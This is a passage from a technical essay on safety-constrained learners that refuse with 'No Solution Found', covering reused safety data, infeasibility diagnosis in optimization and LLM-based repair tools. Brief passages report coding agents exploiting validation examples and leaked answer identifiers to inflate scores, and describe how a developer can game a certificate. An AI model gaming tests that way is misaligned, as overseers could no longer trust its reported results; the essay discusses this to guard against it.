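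Lenders can't easily copy these methods. They would have to test policies on real applicants, including policies that may be unfair, and the effects of a lending rule may not be linear. But they can borrow the idea behind Γ, which depends on the safest option rather than the most profitable one. After an NSF, a lender can drop profit from the objective, search for the fairest policy that meets its other constraints, and test that policy on fresh data. If it passes, the constraints are compatible, and the lender can then work out how much profit it must give up.

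### What newer systems report

Recent Seldonian methods still return the same output for different causes. Weber and colleagues note that it may be impossible to meet all constraints at once, or that there may be too few data, and THEIA returns No Solution Found (NSF) in both cases. It also returns NSF when only one group lacks data, to avoid favoring groups with more records at that group's expense. A lender could act on this refusal much more easily if it included each group's number of records and bounds.

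*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that converts personal data into a form other companies can use to build their own models. FRG aims to keep the gap between groups within a chosen limit, ε, for every model built on the converted data. It proposes one conversion and trains an adversary to predict each person's group from the converted data. It then uses held-out data to bound the gap that the adversary can produce. If the bound is too high, FRG returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) and does not test another conversion on the same data.

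Luo and colleagues connect NSF with cases where ε, δ and the amount of data are all very small. As with approving every loan, there is always a trivial solution, since a conversion that gives everyone the same value is perfectly fair but useless. The developer wants to know whether a useful conversion can pass, and can partly work this out in advance. If ε and δ are both 0.05 and the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, a conversion needs at least about 770 pairs of people to pass the test, even when the observed gap is zero.

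A method from outside lending gives more informative refusals. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, look for types of task on which an AI agent's chosen way of working loses its advantage over an alternative. The method uses one set of tasks to find a rule that gives more weight to certain types, then checks the result on separate tasks. Each planned claim ends with one of five labels:

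- "Confirmed" means that the claim passed every check.
- "Not confirmed" means that the other checks passed but the statistical bound did not support the claim.
- "Failed discovery" means that no rule met the initial requirements.
- "Failed feasibility" means that the chosen rule had too little support in the new tasks or broke a limit set in advance.
- "Abstained" means that the rule changed too much when the researchers resampled the data.

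The remedy depends on the label. Low support can be addressed with more independent tasks, an unstable rule with better task descriptions, and an unsupported claim with more statistical power or a change in how the agent works.

In a simulation that they call Study C, Xu and colleagues set up five situations and ran 500 trials of each, recording which check failed:

| Situation | Trials blocked | Check that failed |
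|---|---|---|
| Weight heavily concentrated on a few tasks | 100% | Effective sample size and largest weight |
| Largest weight too high, effective sample size adequate | 100% | Largest weight |
| Too little data within the splits, overall checks passed | 100% | Support within the splits |
| Several rules almost tied | 95.8% | Stability |
| Stable rule with a real effect | 0% | None |

The recorded check matched the planted fault, which is encouraging but not surprising, since the researchers designed each situation around an existing check. A lender's data may have several faults at once, or one that nobody thought to check for. Still, if a system records which check failed, its developer can start investigating there.

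The label "not confirmed" leaves the 2019 question open, because it applies both when there is no effect and when the test was too weak to detect one. In a study of agents running on the language model Qwen3-8B, a gain of 3.75 percentage points in the first set of tasks fell to zero in the second. Of the ten planned claims, two ended as "not confirmed" and eight as "abstained". The second set had only 40 tasks, and reweighting reduced the effective sample size to about 20. In simulations with those numbers, Xu and colleagues found that the test would detect even a ten-point effect only 3.9% of the time.

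Doubling the number of tasks to 80 while the effective sample size stayed at 20 raised the detection rate only to 4.35%. The rate reached about 40% with 200 tasks and an effective sample size of 100. A lender that responds to NSF by collecting more data may also gain little. If the bound is wide because the records include few women, another thousand applications from men will do little to narrow it.

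## A developer who revises and retests after each refusal

Suppose the lender's learner returns NSF and explains that the gap between the approval rates of men and women is too wide. The developer adjusts the model to narrow the gap, retests it on the same safety data, and repeats this until a model passes. Even if every revision is sensible, the final pass is weaker evidence of fairness than a pass on the first attempt. The developer has had several chances to pass by luck, and has used what each refusal revealed about the safety data to choose the next model.

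### Why FRG allows only one candidate

FRG, the method for converting personal data into a fair form, tests one candidate and stops. Luo and colleagues explain that testing another after a failure would create the "multiple comparisons problem". Every extra test is another chance of a wrong pass, as with the insulin learner's 27 options. If someone runs an algorithm k times, Thomas and colleagues put the probability that it ever returns a violating solution at no more than min{1, kδ}. With δ at 0.05, that limit is 25% for five runs and 100% for twenty, where it guarantees nothing.

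The kδ limit assumes that each run, taken alone, errs with probability at most δ. That is true only if the safety data do not influence the choice of candidate. A developer who learns that the model turned down too many young women in the safety data can adjust it to suit those particular women. The gap in the safety data will then shrink more than the gap among future applicants, and an unfair model may have far more than a 5% chance of passing.

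FRG's search can also overfit the candidate data, so Luo and colleagues inflate the bound during the search, much as the basic Seldonian algorithm doubles its margin. If they inflate it too little, the only result is an extra NSF, because the search has not used the safety data and the safety test can still catch the overfitting. A developer who searches on the safety data has no unused data left for that test.

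### How badly a reused test can mislead

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, ran an experiment with holdout data, which, like safety data, is kept back for testing. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label set by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their analyst trained on half the records, held out the rest, and kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each. The 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training half then voted on each label. Over 100 runs, the average accuracy on the holdout data was above 63%.

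The analyst learned only whether each variable passed a check on the holdout data, but thousands of these answers were enough to produce 13 points of accuracy from pure noise.

Ordinary reuse seems to do less damage. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful longer than worst-case theory suggests. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements in a single score, which reveals little about the test data.

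Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when the feedback is richer. Their attacker submits thousands of random routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of two language models, and uses the feedback to combine them by majority vote. In one version, the attacker sees an overall score only when it sets a new record. In the other, the attacker sees the score on each task for any router that no earlier router dominates. Averaged over four benchmarks, the combined router ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

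A learner that explains its refusals by listing a bound for each constraint may be open to the same attack, because such a list is much like a list of scores by task. But the attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

AI agents make it easy to produce a long series of revisions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and tested them all on the same 2,000 or 10,000 records. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the changes the system adopted were not real improvements when checked on 50,000 held-out records. With their method, REUSE, the figure was 0%. REUSE gives the language model the identity of the change the system adopted, if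 any, but no information about the scores.

The false improvements did little harm in that experiment, since REUSE's final classifiers were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. But in a safety test, a single false pass can put a harmful model into use.

Detailed failure reports are a particular risk. *What Fits* describes agents that had access to individual validation examples and were told to maximize their score aggressively. They found strategies that did not work without that access. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents write programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. The first study's failure report included the identifiers that a correct program would have output. The experimenters removed those identifiers for the second study and scored the final programs on recordings that the agents had not used for optimization.

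### What an explanation costs

A developer who gets only a few refusals learns much less than these agents do. We can calculate how much that knowledge weakens the safety test by counting the candidates that the test's answers could lead to.

Suppose the developer allows five rounds, stops at the first pass, and sees only pass or fail. The developer uses the candidate data to choose the first candidate. The developer needs a second only if the first fails, so could choose it before running any test. The same is true of the third, fourth and fifth. The candidate data therefore determine all five in advance, however many the developer ends up testing. If each test has an error probability of δ′, the chance that any violating candidate passes is at most 5δ′. To keep this bound at 0.05, the developer sets δ′ to 0.01.

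Now suppose that each failure comes with one of three reasons, computed from the safety data. They might be the three verdicts on failed candidates in the lending example: undecided, unpromising and refuted. The developer can respond to each reason differently, so there are three possible second candidates. There are nine possible third candidates, one for each pair of reasons, and so on:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

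The developer still tests at most five, but the choice of five now depends partly on the safety data. The error budget has to cover all 121, so δ′ falls to 0.05/121, or about 0.0004.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the general rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose the earlier answers can take N possible forms, and for each fixed form the next test errs with probability at most β. Then it errs with probability at most Nβ, even though the data determine which form the answers take. The rule holds however the developer revises, including by guesswork, provided the developer learns nothing else about the safety data.

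A smaller δ′ means a wider margin, and so more data. The lender's candidate with a true g of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.30 needs about 610 safety points for an even chance of passing a single test at 0.05. For five rounds with a total error of 0.05, the numbers are:

| What each failure reveals | Possible candidates | δ′ per test | Safety points for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the candidate failed | 5 | 0.01 | 1,220 |
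| One of three reasons | 121 | 0.0004 | 2,520 |
| Which of three constraints failed | 2,801 | 0.00002 | 3,850 |
| The bound, rounded to one of 20 values | 168,421 | 0.0000003 | 5,610 |

(Three constraints can fail in seven combinations, which is why naming them reveals more than giving one of three reasons.)

Reporting one of three reasons with each refusal roughly doubles the data that the developer needs. The data requirement grows much more slowly than the number of possible candidates, because the margin widens only slowly as δ′ shrinks. But an unrounded bound can take so many values that counting the possible candidates gives no useful guarantee. Very small values of δ′ also make the Student's t approximation less reliable, because it is least accurate far out in the tail.

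These figures are for the worst case, which the guarantee has to cover because nobody can tell from the final pass how much the revisions depended on the safety data. Few developers would have 121 different plans, and many revisions depend little on that data.

The count also depends on the developer stopping at the first pass. If the developer keeps looking for a better model after one passes, "pass" and "fail" can each lead to a different next candidate, so five rounds can produce up to 31 possible candidates. Sun and colleagues account for this in REUSE, which continues after each success, by dividing the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could occur.

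### Diagnosing from the candidate data

The developer can avoid most of this problem by computing the diagnosis from the candidate data. The learner runs the safety test and reports only pass or fail. It then uses the candidate data to estimate which constraint the candidate probably breaks, by how much, and how many more records might help. The developer could have computed these estimates before the test, so the only thing they learn about the safety data is that the candidate failed. There are still only five possible candidates, and δ′ stays at 0.01. The explanation can be as detailed as the developer likes, down to individual records.

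The diagnosis may be too favorable because the optimizer chose the candidate using the same data. The developer can reduce this problem by setting aside part of the candidate data for diagnosis and not letting the optimizer use it. Dwork and colleagues make a similar suggestion for a test that only flags failures. They suggest getting estimates from a separate data set, which often uses less data than releasing numbers from the test itself.

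*AIRA_2* (2026), a system of AI agents that do machine learning research, makes this kind of split. It uses one tenth of the labeled training data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final result. Neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives scores on the test data.

The diagnosis data also become less reliable as the developer revises in response to them. But the worst result is a misleading diagnosis and another NSF, because a revision that wrongly passes on the diagnosis data would still have to pass the safety test.

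The precision of the diagnosis depends on how the data are split between choosing a candidate and testing it. In the 2019 regression algorithm, the candidate data are a quarter the size of the safety data, so margins computed from them are about twice as wide. Luo and colleagues instead used 90% of the training data to choose the candidate and 10% for the fairness test in their experiments. A developer who expects many refusals may want to move some records from the safety data to the candidate data, although this makes the test less likely to pass a safe model.

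A diagnosis from the safety data is harmless if all later tests use new records. The developer can then examine the old records freely and add them to the candidate data.

### Fresh data, noisy answers and continuous monitoring

With **fresh data** for every round, the learner can give any explanation. The developer still has five chances to pass by luck, so each test needs a δ′ of 0.01, which takes about 1,220 points in the lending example. Five rounds would take up to 6,100 points, compared with 2,520 for a single reused set with three reasons. The developer needs data only for the rounds that take place, so this option can use less data if an early candidate is likely to pass. But Dwork and colleagues point out that collecting a new holdout set each time is very costly and analysts often reuse the old one instead.

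**Noisy answers** hide the details that a developer could overfit to. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single record. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the team made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

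The permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout size, according to Hardt's blog post *The reusable holdout* (2015). Thomas and colleagues suggest that a Seldonian algorithm might use such techniques to test several candidates. But by the formula in the proof, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the answers to five questions are all accurate to within 0.05, with a budget of five noisy answers, would require about 18 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with less cautious settings and 10,000 holdout records. Adding noise suits a team with thousands of questions better than a developer with five, who can use a smaller δ′ instead.

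**Tests valid under continuous monitoring** are for a developer who retests the same candidate as records arrive. If every test uses the same δ, a candidate slightly over the limit gets many chances to pass by luck, and one exactly at the limit will eventually pass if testing never stops. Thomas and colleagues propose confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size at once. The developer can check after each new record and stop at any time, but the margin is wider at any given sample size. A confidence sequence for one candidate does not cover a new candidate that the developer adapted to the records already seen.

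A developer who doesn't know how many rounds of revision the model will take can assign round t a fraction 1/(t(t+1)) of δ. These fractions sum to 1 over infinitely many rounds, and Sun and colleagues use them for REUSE's rounds. If the developer learns only whether each test passed or failed, the fifth test has a δ′ of about 0.0017 and needs about 1,940 points, compared with 1,220 if the developer commits to five rounds in advance.

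### Changing the requirement instead of the model

So far the developer has been trying to build a fairer model. But a developer who knows why a model failed can also change the test until the model passes. This is gaming if the model gets approved without any improvement in what the test is meant to measure.

Suppose the limit on the approval gap is 0.23 and a candidate narrowly fails because its upper bound on g is 0.005. If the developer loosened the limit to 0.24, the same candidate would pass. This would be statistically sound, because the bound shows with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 0.235. But the lender would still have no certificate for the original limit of 0.23.

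Raising δ weakens the guarantee less obviously. With the lender's 400 safety points, changing δ from 0.05 to 0.10 shrinks the margin from about 0.025 to 0.019, which is just enough for this candidate to pass, but the certificate now allows twice the chance of error. A developer who would always have raised δ to 0.10 after a failure had a 10% error rate from the start, even if the first test, at 0.05, passed. The change may also do little for the model. When Luo and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.01 to 0.15, the larger ones improved predictions only marginally.

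If only one constraint failed, the developer can pass the next test by dropping it. The developer could also add selected data, such as records from branches where men and women already had similar approval rates. The safety test assumes that its data are an untampered sample of the people the model will affect, so passing it with selected records gives little evidence about how the model will treat people the selection left out.

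A developer can also make each of these changes honestly. If two constraints conflict, the developer has to loosen or drop one. A limit may have been a careless guess. A data set with too few women needs more records from women, and adding them is honest as long as the developer doesn't choose the records for their outcomes. An outsider can't tell an honest change from gaming by looking at the final certificate, because it covers only the requirement in force at the last test.

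The developer should therefore keep a revision history with every candidate tested, the limits and δ in force, the data used, and what the developer learned from each failure. The history can include bounds from the safety data if the developer doesn't see them until the revisions are over. REUSE, for example, keeps a running lower bound on total improvement for auditors and does not show it to the model that proposes changes. A regulator can use the history to add up the chances of error and check whether the developer changed a limit just after a model failed to meet it. The history might show that a candidate passed at a limit of 0.24 on the third attempt, after two failures at 0.23, which is much more useful to a regulator than a record that says only "passed".

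## An optimization model whose constraints cannot all hold

A developer whose constraints conflict has to loosen or drop one, but first needs to know which ones conflict. Optimization modelers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. An optimization model lists the quantities to choose, the constraints on them and usually an objective, such as cost. A solver searches for the best choice that meets every constraint. If no choice does, the model is infeasible. The numbers in such a model are normally given rather than estimated from data, so the solver can often prove that the constraints conflict. A learner can use these methods, but has to allow for its statistical margins.

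### Proving that no solution exists

Suppose a hospital ward is planning a night shift with x nurses and y assistants. It needs at least ten people, but only four nurses and five assistants are available:

- x + y ≥ 10
- x ≤ 4
- y ≤ 5

We can prove that this is impossible by rewriting the two caps as −x ≥ −4 and −y ≥ −5 and adding all three inequalities. The left side cancels, which leaves 0 ≥ 1. Any x and y that met all three constraints would make this statement true, so no such x and y exist.

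When a set of linear inequalities has no solution, it is always possible to multiply each inequality by some nonnegative number and add the results to get a contradiction. This combination is called a Farkas certificate, and anyone can check it with simple arithmetic without trusting the solver. A model that requires whole numbers may have no such certificate, because its inequalities can have fractional solutions even when they have no whole-number ones.

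### The deletion filter

The ward's three constraints form an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS): they cannot all hold, but can once any one of them is removed. Real models may have thousands of constraints, most of which have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose the ward also requires at least two nurses, x ≥ 2. The deletion filter drops each constraint in turn and checks whether the rest can hold:

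| Constraint dropped | Can the rest hold? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≥ 10 | Yes | Puts it back |
| x ≥ 2 | No | Leaves it out for good |
| x ≤ 4 | Yes | Puts it back |
| y ≤ 5 | Yes | Puts it back |

The three constraints that remain are the IIS. One pass is enough because the filter puts a constraint back only if the conflict at that stage depends on it, and removing other constraints later cannot make it unnecessary.

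Chinneck and Dravnieks published the method in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991). They argued that the main difficulty in linear programming had become formulating large models correctly rather than solving them. Their algorithm was guaranteed to find at least one minimal conflict in an infeasible model. Commercial solvers began to include such tools in 1994, according to Chinneck's *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (2007). The book also cites a 2003 survey in which 27 of 44 solvers and modeling systems could analyze infeasibility. The open-source solver SCIP added a tool for finding minimal conflicts in version 10, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025).

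The filter needs one feasibility check per constraint. For linear models this is usually quick, because each check is very similar to the one before, but it is slow when variables must be whole numbers. With nonlinear constraints, a solver may fail to find a solution that exists, so Chinneck calls the filter's output a "minimal intractable subsystem", meaning a minimal set of constraints that a particular solver, with particular settings, could not satisfy.

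An IIS can also be too long to read. In one network model, Chinneck shows an IIS of 22 balance equations and five limits on individual flows. Adding up the equations cancels nearly all the variables and leaves a requirement that four flows, minus a fifth that cannot be negative, total 60,342. The caps on the four flows add up to only 53,886, so the network is short by 6,456 units. A manager could understand this shortfall much more easily than the original 27 constraints.

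### A second conflict and the smallest repair

Now suppose the ward has 14 patients, and a nurse can look after two and an assistant one. This adds the constraint 2x + y ≥ 14. Four nurses and five assistants can look after only 13 patients, so this constraint and the two caps form a second IIS.

The deletion filter returns only one IIS, and the order of the checks determines which. If it checks the ten-person minimum first, it permanently removes it, because the patient requirement still conflicts with the caps. If it checks the patient requirement first, the manager sees only the conflict over the ten-person minimum.

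A manager who sees only that conflict might drop the ten-person minimum and run the solver again. The model would still be infeasible, so the manager might drop the patient requirement too, giving up both standards over a shortage of one person. Raising either cap by one would resolve both conflicts. With a fifth nurse, the ward has ten people who can look after 15 patients. With a sixth assistant instead, it has ten people who can look after exactly 14.

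Finding which constraints conflict is therefore different from finding the smallest repair. A manager who repairs the model by removing constraints has to remove at least one from every IIS. For the ward, removing either cap is enough, but a manager who keeps both caps has to remove both requirements. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with parents who want to go shopping, cook dinner and take their children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so there is one conflict and two ways to resolve it, by giving up dinner or the match.

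A complete diagnosis would list every IIS. For linear inequalities, Gleeson and Ryan showed in *Identifying Minimally Infeasible Subsystems of Inequalities* (1990) that the IISs correspond to the corners of a geometric shape, which is made up of all the multipliers that produce a contradiction. The ward's shape has two corners:

| Constraint | Multiplier in the headcount conflict | Multiplier in the patient conflict |
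|---|---|---|
| x + y ≥ 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x + y ≥ 14 | 0 | 1 |
| x ≤ 4 | 1 | 2 |
| y ≤ 5 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the two columns is also a valid Farkas certificate, but it uses all four constraints. A certificate can therefore prove that a model is infeasible and still include more constraints than are needed to make it infeasible.

The number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so listing them all is often impractical. Finding the smallest IIS is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Finding the fewest constraints to relax is also NP-hard, as Sankaran proved in *A note on resolving infeasibility in linear programs by constraint relaxation* (1993). In *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti (2026) found an IIS and proved it was the smallest for about half of the 30 competition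 models he tried. The smallest IIS may not always be worth computing. Fischetti cites a comparison in which it took about 10,000 times as long to compute as the IIS from a commercial solver, and was more than two constraints shorter in only 7% of cases.

The manager may also want to loosen constraints rather than remove them. The usual method gives each constraint a slack variable, which measures how far a solution breaks it, and minimizes the total slack. For the ward, the minimum is 1, reached by adding one nurse or one assistant. But the answer depends on how much weight each slack gets. If an extra person counts four times as much as lowering a requirement by one, the smallest weighted total comes from lowering both requirements, to nine people and 13 patients. Chinneck lists several other definitions of the "best fix", such as changing the fewest constraints.

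An IIS also does not explain why the constraints conflict. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) describes a supply chain model in which an inventory equation conflicts with a capacity limit. Someone may have understated the capacity, overstated the demand or entered the wrong delivery time, and each mistake needs a different correction. Loosening the limit could make the model feasible by letting a warehouse order ten times what it can physically handle.

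### Putting the diagnosis into words

A ward manager is unlikely to read inequalities. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) presented OptiChat, a chatbot that combined the language model GPT-4 with the solver Gurobi. Gurobi found an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. GPT-4 explained the IIS in plain language and suggested which numbers to change. Once the user agreed, Gurobi used slack variables to calculate the smallest change that would let all the model's constraints hold.

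Fifteen people tested OptiChat. The eight with no experience repairing infeasible models reported success on 88% of the models they tried, and the seven with experience reported success on 97%. These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported and come from artificial faults. The team had made working models infeasible by changing a number or adding a constraint. When asked whether the chatbot's mistakes were easy to correct, the experienced users most often gave a neutral answer.

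A later version, described in *OptiChat* (2025) by Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, also answers other questions about a model. The team tested it on 172 questions that 29 experts had written with reference answers. On questions about infeasibility, accuracy ranged from 54% to 90% depending on the language model. When the team removed the built-in diagnostic functions, so that the language model had to write its own code, accuracy fell to 0% for GPT-4.1 and 33% for o3. Newer models write much better code, so those two figures are probably out of date. An answer counted as correct if the system chose the right function and inputs, which does not show whether a manager would have understood the answer.

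Both versions look for the smallest change that makes the model feasible. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers several repairs instead. Its system, MOID, plans delivery routes by weighing distance against constraint violations. It finds a range of routes, from short ones that break the constraints badly to longer ones that nearly meet them. A language model then writes a program that calculates which changes to the constraints would allow each route, such as a larger vehicle or a later delivery time.

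Li and colleagues tried MOID on 50 types of infeasible routing problem, each with 25 locations. On the four types for which they report scores, MOID offered a better range of trade-offs than OptiChat, which is unsurprising because OptiChat does not try to keep routes short. They also compared 100 diagnoses with reference answers, and the language models did better with a simple method that loosens each broken constraint just enough. They did not test whether dispatchers made better decisions with several options than with one.

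Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use an IIS to answer questions about a model that does have a solution. A student might ask why a degree plan does not put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The system adds the student's alternative as a constraint, along with a requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the original. There are then three possible results:

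- If a solution exists, the alternative is just as good.
- If there is an IIS that doesn't include the requirement on quality, the alternative breaks the degree's rules.
- If the IIS includes that requirement, the alternative may be allowed but would make the plan worse.

This would have helped the physician in the insulin study. A diagnosis that treated "the treatment must improve" as another constraint would have shown that this requirement conflicted with the limit on high blood sugar.

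The system also links constraints that share variables and gives these links to the language model. With the links, GPT-4o's explanations of degree plans included 84% of the relevant constraints on average, compared with 64% when it had only a list. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. Omitting a constraint matters because it may be the only one the user can change.

Calculating the conflict also helps avoid reporting one that does not exist. When Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a language model why the course was not in semester 3, its answer cited prerequisites, although semester 3 would have been equally good. Their own method correctly found no conflict. They have not yet tested the explanations on students, who may find them hard to read. By a standard readability formula, the degree-plan explanations required about 21 years of formal education, but the intended readers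 are still studying for a bachelor's degree.

### When the margins cause the conflict

The ward's numbers are exact, but a learner's safety test adds a margin for uncertainty to each requirement, so the requirements may appear to conflict only because the learner has too little data.

Suppose a model's average prediction, x, must be at least 4.9 and at most 5.1. With a margin of 0.3, the estimate of x must be at least 5.2 and at most 4.8 to pass, which is impossible. The deletion filter would return the two requirements as an IIS, although any true average between 4.9 and 5.1 meets both.

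The Farkas certificate shows that this conflict comes from the two margins. Adding x ≥ 5.2 and −x ≥ −4.8 gives 0 ≥ 0.4. The original requirements alone would give 0 ≥ −0.2, which is true, but the margins add 0.6 to the right side. The conflict will disappear once the margins add up to 0.2, a third of their present size. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this requires nine times as much data. In the ward's certificate, the requirements give 0 ≥ 1 even without margins, so more data would not help.

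With nine times the data, both requirements can be met only if the estimate is exactly 5.0. If the true average is 5.0 and each test uses a δ of 0.05, an 80% chance of passing both requires about 28 times the original data. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (2023) describes a similar effect in automatic control, where more data reduce the allowance for uncertainty, so more of the controller's possible actions count as safe.

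Most learners have nonlinear constraints, so there may be no certificate to split in this way. The developer can instead rerun the search with every margin set to zero, using the candidate data to avoid weakening later safety tests. If the search finds a solution, the margins probably caused the conflict, and the developer should consider collecting more data. If it finds none, the requirements themselves probably conflict, and the developer can run the deletion filter without margins to find which ones.

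Either result is still an estimate, because the optimizer may overfit the candidate data. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) explains that a solution found without a margin therefore has a significant chance of breaking the true constraint. The requirements may appear compatible in the rerun when they are not.

Chance can also make constraints appear to conflict when they don't. In the example of predicting job applicants' aptitude, if the gaps between the two groups in mean predictions and in mean errors may each be at most 0.1, both requirements can hold only if the gap in mean outcomes is at most 0.2. Suppose the data show a gap of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10. The rerun finds a conflict, but the true gap could easily be 0.15. A developer who responded by loosening a fairness limit might be giving up protection unnecessarily.

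For stronger evidence of a conflict, the developer can loosen each requirement by its margin and search again. If a thorough search still finds no solution, the data probably rule out every option, as in the lender's test. The deletion filter also needs a thorough search. The developer can check any solution the optimizer finds after the filter drops a constraint, but if the optimizer misses a solution that exists, the filter discards a constraint that may be essential to the conflict. When the optimizer finds no solution, the developer should therefore repeat the search from several starting points.

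### Who chooses the repair

The contradiction 0 ≥ 1 doesn't show whether the ward should hire another nurse or lower its standards. A tool that suggests a repair has to favor some changes over others, and it can easily favor relaxing a safety constraint.

One reason is that safety limits are easy to change on paper. The 2023 version of OptiChat is designed to recommend changing numbers that people can alter at low cost. Its instructions to GPT-4 include the example that a company can enlarge a storage tank but cannot add hours to the day. Chen and colleagues describe a chemical plant that cannot reach 99% purity, and call negotiating a lower purity requirement "more actionable" than improving the chemical reaction. That may be sensible for an industrial solvent, but if the product is a medicine, the purity requirement may protect the patient.

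The units can have the same effect. Suppose a tumor classifier may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumors and may send at most 20% of healthy patients for a biopsy. If these requirements conflict, the developer might raise the first limit to 0.3% or the second to 25%. A tool that minimizes the total change would compare 0.002 with 0.05 and recommend raising the first limit, which triples the permitted share of missed cancers.

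Some systems try to repair an infeasible model without anyone choosing how. *ORPilot* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to write optimization models from a description. When the solver finds that an optimization model is infeasible, the tool sends the error back to the language model with a request to revise the optimization model. That makes sense if the language model made a mistake, but the paper notes that it is counterproductive when the user's requirements conflict. It recommends distinguishing the two cases and, in the second, telling the user which requirements conflict.

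Automatic repairs can also make a model feasible without making it sensible. Ao and colleagues had 22 language models repair faulty supply chain models. On average, the language models made only 28% of the infeasible supply chain models feasible, and about a quarter of the feasible repairs broke principles of supply chain management. Two small language models trained by the team for the task made 97% feasible. Newer general language models may also do better. Because feasibility is not enough, Ao and colleagues also check each repair against five rules drawn from inventory theory. A safety-constrained learner would need similar checks for harm.

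A developer can prevent some of these repairs by protecting the safety constraints. According to Chinneck, solvers have let users guide the search for an IIS since 1994, for example by marking constraints that the search must never remove. A repair tool could similarly suggest changes only to the unprotected constraints. For the ward, protecting both requirements leaves the two useful repairs, hiring another nurse or hiring another assistant. If the ward can't hire anyone, the tool should report that no permitted repair exists.

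The explanation should still list a protected constraint if it is part of the conflict. Without the ten-person minimum, the manager would see only two caps, which don't conflict. The explanation should say "The ward is one person short" rather than "The ten-person minimum makes this shift impossible." Both describe the same conflict, but the second could lead the manager to lower the minimum. The manager can decide whether to pay for another nurse, but whoever is responsible for patient safety should decide whether to lower the minimum.

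## A robot given a task it cannot certify

Unlike a ward manager, who knows how many nurses are available, a robot that has to pick up a cup must estimate the cup's weight and position, mostly from camera images. If it finds no safe way to lift the cup, the problem may be the request or those estimates. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a robot's planned movements before it makes them. The system can end without a certified plan in three ways, and only one of them proves that the task is impossible.

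### From an instruction to a certified plan

In LEAP, a language model describes every acceptable robot movement in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, but does not choose the movement itself. The description is a list of requirements of the form g(q, θ) ≥ 0, where q is the planned movement and θ is the scene, with a value for every uncertain quantity. (Behavioral constraints use the opposite sign and require g to be at most zero.) Some requirements come from the instruction, such as that the cup must end up lifted. Others come from physics, such as that the grip must hold the load, or from the robot's limits, such as how far its joints turn. Preferences, such as speed, go into a separate objective.

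The robot represents each estimate as a belief, which consists of a range for one quantity, such as a mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kg, and the evidence for that range. A solver proposes plans, and a verifier certifies a plan only if it meets every requirement for every combination of values in these ranges. The plan must also allow for small errors in how the robot carries it out.

### Three ways to end without a certificate

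Before searching for a plan, the solver calculates bounds on the value of each requirement over all possible movements and all scenes that the beliefs allow. If a requirement's value is always negative, no plan can exist, and LEAP reports the requirements and beliefs responsible. This would happen if the cup were two meters from an arm that reaches one meter.

As Fan and colleagues describe it, this test checks each requirement separately, so it can miss a conflict between them. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 cm above the table to clear a bowl, and at most 8 cm above it to reach the cup. The arm can meet either requirement alone, so neither is negative throughout, and the solver still searches for a plan that does not exist.

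The second outcome is that the search finds nothing. The solver starts from the robot's current position, variations on it and random points, and improves each one step by step. Fan and colleagues note that because this search is local, an empty result does not prove that there is no valid plan. They treat the calculation that finds joint angles to put the robot's hand in a given place the same way. If it does not settle on an answer, LEAP reports "no candidate found". Only a separate, proved bound can establish that a target is out of reach.

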